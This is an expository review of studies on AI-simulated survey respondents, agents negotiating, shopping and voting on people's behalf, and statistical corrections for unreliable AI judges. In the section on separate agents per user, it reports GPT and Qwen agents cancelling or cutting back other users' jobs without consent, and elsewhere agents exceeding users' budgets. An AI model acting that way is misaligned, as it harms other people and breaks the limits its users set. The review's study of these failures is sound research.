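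Later tests by Verasight found much larger errors on other questions. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it gains if simulations look bad, but its best simulation did very well on some questions, which suggests it seriously tried to make them work. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, drew 1,000 adults from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote. They then asked GPT-5.4 how likely each person was to give each answer to 16 questions.

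The simulation was off by 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress and 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, close to the error of an ordinary poll of 1,000 people. The average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points. The error reached 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because a bigger sample reduces random variation but not the model's own errors. The 15,000 interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000.

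The errors were larger in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026), which had GPT-5.2 simulate 2,000 people from their demographics, party and past vote. Over 52 questions, the average error per answer option was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 for politics to 23.4 for health care. Each question had about six options, so the average option drew about 17% of answers. On questions that allowed several answers, the model never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people chose. Morris and Leff argue that simulation works best when people often discuss a topic in public and their opinions follow party lines.

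*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports far smaller errors. It measures error by total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to move to another option to match the real results. After seeing a few examples, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3% on new questions. Morris and Leff's error works out at about 43% on the same measure, though the questions, countries and models all differ.

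Simpler methods can also achieve low errors. The European study's purpose-built language model had an error of 4.5% on another set of questions, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model using demographics and 5.6% for the national figure alone.

Simulated results are usually less accurate for subgroups than for the whole country, because opposite errors no longer cancel. In Morris and colleagues' test, the error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, and the simulated answers for both groups were too close to an even split. By contrast, the Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026) reports that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers nearly universal. Smith's companion article, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, adds that errors were especially large for some groups,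 including Republicans and Black adults.

Differences in how researchers questioned the models may explain part of this conflict. Morris and colleagues asked for probabilities, which let the model divide its response among several answers. A model that has to choose one answer may give a group's most common answer for nearly every member, so a 60–40 split can become almost 100–0.

### Simulated polls in the 2026 midterms

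Elections are a useful test of simulated surveys because the results can be compared with the actual vote count. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that in 14 Senate races, simulated surveys missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls available on the same day. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.

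This is weak evidence that real polls were better. If the two methods were equally accurate and their errors were independent, a gap at least this large in favour of real polls would occur about one time in six. The comparison also used polling averages, which are normally more accurate than a single poll. Still, the result counts against any claim that the simulated polls were more accurate.

The purpose of such a poll is also disputed. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. An election forecaster can use any method that works and doesn't have to talk to voters. But most survey questions are never put to a vote. If a simulation estimates that 52% of parents favour longer school days, a tester can check the figure only by running the survey that the simulation was meant to replace.

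### One person's answers

A digital twin is a simulated respondent meant to answer as one particular person. In the best-known study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The researchers put each person's whole transcript in a prompt and told a language model to answer as that person. The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later.

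The second round provides a human baseline. The twins chose the participant's answer 68.85% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time:

normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

The score of 0.85 is relative to people's own consistency, which counts as 1, so it doesn't mean the twins were right 85% of the time. Random guessing would already score 0.33, and twins given only a person's age, gender, race and ideology scored 0.71. The interviews closed about half of the gap between 0.71 and 1. A score above 1 is possible in principle, for the same reason that a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

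In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's answers 61% of the time when given only their demographics and 73% when given their interviews and other survey answers. People matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time. Some of the model's accuracy came from something close to looking up the answer, since the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it for another four in ten. A simulated person will probably do worse on subjects the interview didn't cover.

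The extra information didn't help with five economic games, in which people decided, for example, how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28.

Researchers at Columbia University tested digital twins on less familiar questions. Toubia and colleagues (2025) built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions, and reported a normalised accuracy of 0.88 on questions they had held back. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average difference between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction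 of the answer scale.

| What GPT-4.1 had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers would achieve most of the 0.748 accuracy. The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over demographics alone, but they did improve the correlation, because a twin can put people in a better order without getting closer to their answers. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4, predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time. Predicting 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it puts the two people in the right order. Even with this improvement, the correlation was only 0.197, so the twins' answers explained only about 4% of the variation between people.

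The group averages were poor too, differing from people's by 0.352 standard deviations on average. This is about the average error from surveying five people, since the average error from surveying n people is about 0.8/√n standard deviations. Peng and colleagues' comparison to the error from surveying about ten people is therefore generous.

Park and colleagues reported higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, partly because they calculated them differently. They correlated each person's answers with the twin's answers across many questions. This correlation can be high simply because nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions and low answers to others. Peng and colleagues instead calculated a correlation for each question, across people. A company that wants to know which customers will buy its product needs the correlation across people.

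The rest of the difference probably comes from the questions. The General Social Survey mostly asks about fairly stable attitudes and circumstances that fit with a person's other answers, while many of the Columbia studies asked people to react to something new. An old model is unlikely to be the main cause, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results overall. The lack of interviews is also unlikely to be the main cause, since Park and colleagues' twins did about as well with survey answers instead.

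### Predicting unasked questions in Taiwan and Europe

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on a 2024 Taiwanese election survey. The models were given a respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and had to predict the respondent's answers to 14 others. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always picking the most common answer. A random forest, a statistical prediction method, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents.

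Ku and colleagues point out that the language model, Qwen, reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy. But always predicting the most common answer reached 80% of it. Qwen improved on that baseline by 5.5 points and the random forest by 11.7, so Qwen achieved a little under half of the random forest's improvement.

The models also had help from the prompt, which included figures for how the population as a whole had answered each of the 14 questions. Someone simulating a survey instead of running it wouldn't have those figures.

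Accuracy varied greatly by topic. The three models averaged 67% on which party would do most for welfare, but only 23% on where respondents placed themselves between independence from China and unification with it. That question has 11 possible answers, which makes an exact match harder, but the random forest got 56% on it.

Individual predictions were weaker still in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which used Qwen and Llama models and the European Social Survey. Within countries, the average correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.027. A regression using age, gender, education, income and political leaning had a median correlation of 0.21. This gap is large, even though the regression had the advantage of being fitted to the human answers. When the question was how people felt about their household income, the simulated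 answers had a correlation of −0.15 with the real ones, so people predicted to feel better about their income tended to feel slightly worse about it.

### Variation and relations between answers

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate social and political groups while answering as participants in an American election survey. Its average ratings were within one standard deviation of people's, but its ratings varied less than people's did.

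The relations between traits and ratings were often wrong as well. Bisbee and colleagues used regressions to estimate how the ratings changed with each trait, such as age or party, when the other traits stayed the same. In the simulated data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. A researcher could then conclude that older people like a group more when they actually like it less.

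Some loss of variation is unavoidable when the aim is to predict individuals. If the best possible linear predictions correlate with people's answers at r, then

standard deviation of predictions = r × standard deviation of answers

With a correlation of 0.6, the predictions should vary only 60% as much as people's answers. Adding random differences would restore the variation but make more individual predictions wrong, so a tester has to choose between the best guess for each person and realistic variation across the group. As expected, predictions in Ku and colleagues' study varied less than people's answers did, 72% as much for the random forest and 67% to 85% as much for the three language models.

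Besides varying too little, simulated respondents hold opinions that match their political ideology too closely. In Park and colleagues' revised study, people's attitudes correlated with their ideology at 0.26 on average, compared with 0.57 for simulated twins given only demographics and 0.38 for twins given interviews and survey answers. Real people mix liberal and conservative views more than their twins do, so a study that used the twins would overestimate polarisation.

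### Effects of experimental treatments

The most favourable evidence for simulation comes from experiments. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. For each condition, they had GPT-4 answer as Americans with different backgrounds, then calculated the simulated effects by comparing its average answers between conditions. These effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and predicted them at least as well as human forecasters did.

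Simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. The economist Bickley, discussing a later version of the study in *Nature*, notes that GPT-4's effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A researcher who plans an experiment expecting double the true effect will recruit only a quarter of the participants needed, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

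In that version, the model was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, while Pew found especially large errors for Republicans. The two results are compatible because a simulation can estimate a group's opinions poorly and still accurately predict how much a message changes them.

Cui and colleagues (2025) had less encouraging results when they simulated 156 published studies in psychology and management. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that their models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that weren't significant in people. On those figures, a significant result in the simulation would be about as likely whether or not people showed the effect, so it would be almost no evidence that they do.

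That reading may be too harsh. Both figures are maximums and may come from different models. Some effects that weren't significant in people may also be real but too small for the original study to detect. Inflated effects would help explain the pattern, because doubling a small effect can make it significant. Simulations did worse on interactions, where a treatment works differently for different people or in different circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites an earlier version of the study in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions.

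Park and colleagues' twins also took part in five experiments, and the 2024 version reports a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human effect sizes. One human effect, at 9.45 standard deviations, was over ten times as large as any of the others. Without it, the correlation is about 0.75. In the revised version, no human effect exceeds 0.90 standard deviations, and the correlation for the best-informed twins is 0.92. Five experiments are too few to estimate the correlation well.

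Twins given only demographics overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those given the most information by 4.9, much more than in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments. Researchers usually divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers, so too little variation makes the effect look larger. But in the survey questions, the demographics-only twins' answers varied 70% as much as people's, which would inflate an effect by a factor of only 1.4. Either the variation shrank much more in the experiments or the twins responded too strongly to the treatments.

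### A game in which people think a few steps ahead

Gao and colleagues (2025, *PNAS*) tested models on a money-request game. Each of two players asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, you should ask for 19. If you expect them to ask for 19, you should ask for 18, and so on. The amount therefore gives some idea of how many steps ahead a player thinks. In the original experiment, most people asked for 17 or 18.

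Nearly every approach that Gao and colleagues tried failed to reproduce the distribution of human choices in a game. The causes differed between models and prompts, so there was no single error to correct. The failure is more surprising because the game has only ten choices and requires no cultural knowledge.

Other simulations failed because they were too good at the task. In the Columbia studies, twins tended to correctly answer factual questions that people got wrong. They also didn't reproduce the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it sits between two extremes. Peng and colleagues told the model how each person had scored on 11 tests of cognitive ability, but it still didn't repeat that person's mistakes.

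### Memorised studies

A model may reproduce the result of a famous experiment because its training data included that result. Textbooks and later papers describe classic experiments many times, so a successful replication could be recall and show nothing about how the model would handle a new study.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai changed the details of three of the four experiments they simulated so that a model couldn't copy an exact passage from its training data. The model could still recognise the original experiment, however.

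Unpublished studies are a stronger test. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions remained accurate for experiments that nobody had published or posted online before its training data ended. The model can't have memorised those results, so recall doesn't explain its overall success. Researchers have to repeat the test for every new model, because its training data may include the same experiments.

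The Columbia studies suggest that familiarity with an experiment still matters. People tend to keep whichever option is already selected for them (the default effect). The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new version. More generally, Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to follow the published literature when it made a clear prediction.

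These findings are compatible. A new experiment on vaccination messages may resemble dozens of earlier ones, and a model that has learned from them can forecast the result without having seen it. Such a forecast is useful in the way an expert's is, but it is least reliable when people behave differently from what the literature predicts, and researchers often run experiments to find those cases.

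### Choosing the settings

Researchers who simulate respondents must choose a model, a temperature, the personal details to include and the layout of the questionnaire. Many combinations are defensible, and they can give very different results, even apart from the effects of wording. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used 252 combinations to simulate the same 85 people, who had completed one questionnaire on whether the world is just and another on their feelings towards Black and white Americans.

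The two scores correlated at 0.26 in the human data and at anywhere from −0.26 to 0.71 in the simulations. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 with detailed demographics and one question at a time. With the other settings unchanged, the correlation was 0.00 at temperature 0.5 and −0.18 at temperature 1.5.

Some of this spread is chance. With 85 people, a correlation near 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.1, and Cummins simulated each person once per combination. If every combination had the same underlying correlation of 0.21 (the average), about 230 results would range from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. The actual range is clearly wider, so the settings matter, but a difference between two neighbouring temperatures could be mostly noise. The human figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45.

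No combination of settings was best at everything. Combinations that ranked people well on one questionnaire tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.40), although no ranking correlated with the real one above 0.36. But how closely a combination matched the spread of answers on one questionnaire was nearly unrelated to how closely it did so on the other (0.12). The best settings for one question may therefore be poor settings for the next. When Morris and colleagues added voting records, an extra attitude question and a newer model, their estimate for the congressional vote improved, but their estimate for Trump's approval got worse.

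Repeating a simulation doesn't show whether its results match people's answers. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues surveyed people about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 simulated datasets. The simulated results could be very similar from week to week without matching people's answers as closely.

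With so many defensible choices, researchers can also easily get the result they want, even unintentionally. A researcher who expects two attitudes to be related can try a few settings and stop at the first that agrees. Cummins recommends running many combinations, reporting the full range of results, and registering the chosen settings before using them for a decision. Human answers can help researchers choose settings or, with the right statistical method, correct the simulated answers, provided the human answers come from the population and questions of interest. If the simulated results range from −0.26 to 0.71, as they did here, they don't even establish whether the two attitudes rise together, and the researcher will have to ask people.

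## Trials of models acting for a person in a negotiation, market or vote

A stand-in party should get a good result for the person it represents, whereas a digital twin should give the answer that person would give. Someone who sends an agent to buy a used car wants a good car at a low price, even if they would have overpaid if they had bought it themselves. The agent has to know what the person wants and keep to limits such as a budget. It should also reach the same result when irrelevant details change, such as the order in which the cars appear.

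Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied a game in which a model can bargain better than the person it acts for. Groups of three trade coloured chips, and the researchers set each player's private value for each colour, so the largest possible total gain from trading is known. In an earlier experiment, groups of people achieved 53.7% of that gain, while simulated groups made up only of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents achieved 59.5%. People tended to propose cautious, even swaps, so a model that predicted their moves perfectly would also have missed the gains they missed.

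The researchers then let 243 people play with help from the agent. When players could hand whole turns to it, groups did 8.4 points better than the earlier human groups. The evidence for a benefit is weak because those earlier groups came from a different experiment, and the p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after correcting for three comparisons. The gain is also larger than the 5.8 points that separated all-agent groups from human ones, so some of it is probably luck. Only 19% of players said they would choose an agent that takes whole turns again, while 44% preferred an adviser whose suggestions they could change.

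The game counts an even swap as a missed opportunity, but some people care about being fair. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which Claude traded real goods on behalf of employees, one participant wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". When researchers invent the preferences, they can measure how far an agent falls short of the best deal, but not whether it understands a real person. Trials with real people can test that, but usually nobody knows what the best deal was.

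### Shopping for invented customers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers search for, message and pay agents for 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The customer's gain from an order is:

utility = value × fit − price

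Utility is value times fit, minus the price paid. Value is twice the average price of the items, and fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a meal normally costs $10, its value is $20. When parking is a requirement, buying the meal for $9 from a restaurant with parking gives a utility of $11, while buying it for $7 from one without parking gives −$7.

When the market showed each agent the three best matches for its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total utility for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 lowered total utility by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

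The agents also tended to accept the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time in a test with three competing businesses. Bansal and colleagues reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the first offer, but it was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

Accepting the first offer leaves the customer worse off when a better one comes later. The three businesses were identical in a companion test, though, and if they were identical here too, waiting would have gained the customer nothing. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this habit helps explain the losses when lists are long, because an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first.

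The order of the search results had little effect on the leading models, although Qwen3-4B hired the third-listed contractor 67% of the time. Page layout had a larger effect in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), which fitted a statistical model to a shopping agent's choices. In its September 2025 estimates, moving a product to the top row raised its chance of selection as much as cutting its price by about 29%. Telling the agent to ignore position lowered the equivalent price cut only to about 19%. Also telling it to put price first nearly eliminated the effect, but reduced the weight it gave to customer ratings by three-quarters, which would not suit a shopper who cares about quality.

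### Broken budgets and weaker bargainers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The researchers tried five budgets for each product, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, where the right decision was to walk away.

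Buyers' agents went over budget 0.4% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 2.7% with o3 and 11.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o judged from each conversation whether the two sides had agreed and at what price, so the lowest rates could partly reflect its errors. These averages understate the risk to people with little money, because no agent exceeded a budget at or above the retail price. If all five budget levels count equally, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the three lowest about 20% of the time.

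Payment software could stop agents from exceeding their budgets by refusing any payment above the limit, but it wouldn't stop them from overpaying within the budget. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, several of the weaker models sometimes paid more than retail, often after telling the seller how much they could spend. Agents also won smaller discounts when they had larger budgets. This is partly unavoidable, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only complete a deal at a discount.

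Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured the cost of having a weaker agent by comparing 39 deals that every pairing of models had completed. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, the average discount from the retail price was 6.1%. It fell to 3.0% when GPT-3.5 bought from DeepSeek-R1, and rose to 17.4% when GPT-3.5 was the seller. In monetary terms, GPT-3.5 paid 2% more as a buyer and received 14% less as a seller.

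The average deal was worth about $1.4 million, so these two money figures mostly describe property sales. The seller would also lose much more than 14% of the profit. For example, someone who pays $80 for an item and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 70% of the profit. The models in this trial are now old, but the disadvantage comes from the gap in skill between the two agents, and newer models can also differ in skill.

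### A separate agent for every user

An agent can also fail its user by interfering with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. In its 77 invented scenarios, users shared a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a software release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table shows results for three of these settings when the separate agents could message each other.

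| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code queue: share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, one member of a group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Another agent had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but the message entered that agent's context before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders, Opus 5 met the request 73% of the time with a check that blocked payment until the agent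 had read its messages, and 46% of the time without it.

In the trials with a shared computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to 16. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

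A group score therefore doesn't fully measure how well an agent serves its own user. An agent that cancels a colleague's job may be serving its user well, and a coordinator may raise the total by dropping one user's request. But when a team achieves 12% of the possible value, most users are probably worse off than they need to be.

The results also don't show that separate agents must do worse. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to give urgent patients same-day appointments rather than alternatives such as a waiting list, and to act on information from other callers. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84% without those instructions. Much of the original gap at the clinic therefore came from the agents' default behavior.

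### Trading real goods

For *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then bargained without checking back with them. Anthropic ran the market four times, and the employees exchanged the goods from one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

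For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence is thin. Participants saw the results of all four runs and ranked them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so a survey this small could easily have missed a real preference.

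People also rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was about 4 for both models. If the two sides were buyer and seller, this average would not show an advantage for Opus, because the ratings of deals it won as a buyer would offset the ratings of those it won as a seller.

Still, satisfaction is a poor way to detect a bad deal. Someone who learns only that their bicycle sold for $38 has no reason to suspect that the same buyer would have paid $65. But price doesn't show whether the person wanted the item. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

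### Learning what a person wants

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested more directly whether an agent can learn someone's preferences. In the study, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent to make similar choices for them. They later made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of the new choices when it saw the earlier ones and 71% when it saw the written instructions, compared with 50% for guessing. It did as well with two earlier choices as with the instructions.

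People also had to choose which kind of information their agent would get. They picked the more accurate version no more often than chance would explain, so a person's own view of which agent understands them better may be unreliable.

The match rate measures how well the agent predicts a person's choices, and some mismatches may be in the person's interest. In some pairs, one lottery was better whatever the person's attitude to risk. If someone picked the worse lottery by mistake and the agent picked the better one, the agent's choice counted as a mismatch.

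### Votes cast for people

In a vote, there is often no best option apart from what the voter prefers, so the person's own ballot is a more natural standard. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used choices that Brazilians had made between policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than a rule that each person always sides with the candidate who shares their political leaning. Beating that rule is a modest test, but it suggests that the models learned something about individuals beyond their political leaning.

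*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared models' ballots with those of 180 students who had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on city projects in Zurich. In the main version, each voter picked five of 24 projects. The overlap score for two ballots was the number of projects on both divided by the number on at least one. GPT-4's average score was 0.18 without information about the student and 0.30 when it was given the student's district and priorities. A score of 0.30 means that the ballots shared roughly two of their five projects, compared with about one for random picks.

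Giving GPT-4 the students' priorities also made it follow them too closely. It voted for projects in a student's own district and favourite category more often than the students did. A student who says transport matters most may still vote for a park in another part of the city.

Yang, Dailisan and colleagues reversed the order of the projects to test whether irrelevant details affected the rankings. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between LLaMA-2's overall rankings before and after the reversal was −0.2, so the original ranking had largely disappeared. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but reversing the projects' ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the list. The students had seen only one order, so there is no human baseline, and both models are now several generations old.

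With current models, the outcome also depends on factors unrelated to people's preferences. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people and divided a budget between four priorities. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative or spoke later. It was also closer if Claude Opus 5 represented them, and further away if Mistral Large did. A city that let residents bring their own agents could therefore give more influence to those with better models.

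Anthis and colleagues then had 746 real people try three ways of contributing to a budget. Participants preferred having an agent speak for them over giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves. These preference ratings can't show whether an agent won its user a fair share of influence.

Satisfaction had proved uninformative in an earlier experiment, where simulated people readily approved written policy statements and all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes a plan for a more direct check with real people. The researcher would ask participants how well their agent represented them, then put the same survey questions to the agent and the person separately and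 compare the answers.

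## Statistical theory of correcting for an unreliable judge or simulator

A tester who knows how often a judge or simulator is wrong can correct the results. The tester estimates the model's error on a calibration sample, a set of items with both human and model answers, then removes the estimated error from the results on a much larger set that only the model has answered. The method is sound, but it usually saves less human work than testers hope.

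### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that marks answers as pass or fail can fail a good answer or pass a bad one. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 80% of bad ones. If 70% of a chatbot's answers are good, the judge passes 63% of all answers correctly (0.7 × 0.9) and another 6% by mistake (0.3 × 0.2), so the measured pass rate is 69%. If 50% of a second chatbot's answers are good, its measured pass rate is 55% (0.45 + 0.10). The first chatbot's rate is nearly right because the good answers wrongly failed (7% of the total) almost offset the bad answers wrongly passed (6%), but the measured gap between the two chatbots is 14 points instead of 20.

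Let θ be the true share of good answers, a the share of good answers that the judge passes, and b the share of bad answers that it fails. The observed pass rate is

p = θa + (1 − θ)(1 − b)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the two chatbots, the formula gives (0.69 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 70% and (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 50%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges and adds a confidence interval.

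The denominator, a + b − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by J restores the gap between the chatbots, but it also magnifies random error:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge has marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration sample. With 1,000 judged answers and a calibration sample of 100 good and 100 bad ones, the estimate for the better chatbot has a margin of error of 7.9 points. Even with an unlimited number of judged answers, the margin would be 6.8 points. If people marked 200 random answers and the tester ignored the judge, it would be 6.4 points.

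Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be to be worth using. If half of the answers are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time. If 90% of the answers are good, it has to be right about 93% of the time. None of the seven judges they tried on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

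Part of the problem is that the formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the calibration answers are a random sample, the share that people marked good is also an estimate of the pass rate θ, which the formula does not use. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the pass rate and both error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range consistent with the human labels. This introduces a small bias but reduces random variation. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when it also grouped answers by the judge's confidence.

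### Different error rates for different systems

Testers need fewer labels if they measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system, but this works only if those rates are the same for each system. Suppose chatbots A and B both answer 70% of questions well, and the judge passes 90% of good answers from either. It fails 80% of A's bad answers but only 60% of B's, which are more convincing. The observed pass rates are then 69% for A and 75% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 70% for A and 79% for B, which widens B's false lead from six points to nine. Self-preference could easily cause this problem, since a judge may accept its own model's mistakes more readily than another's.

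*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case in which a correction with shared error rates made a comparison between two models less accurate. On biology exam questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (J = 0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind). Separate error rates for each model gave an estimate close to zero, but the interval, from −64 to +53, was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

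Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing a correction, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. On maths questions the two models were almost equally accurate, and chance could explain the difference in J (0.40 against 0.52). The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Checking J also requires human labels for every system, which removes much of the benefit of sharing them.

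### Adding the average human-minus-model difference

A more general method doesn't need error rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average model answer over many items + average of (human answer − model answer) over the calibration sample

The correction works for ratings and amounts as well as yes/no answers, and for simulated respondents as well as judges. Suppose a council simulates 10,000 residents and finds that 62% support a bus lane. It also asks 200 real residents, and 50% support the lane, compared with 61% of their simulated versions. The simulation overstates support by 11 points among these 200, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 11 = 51%.

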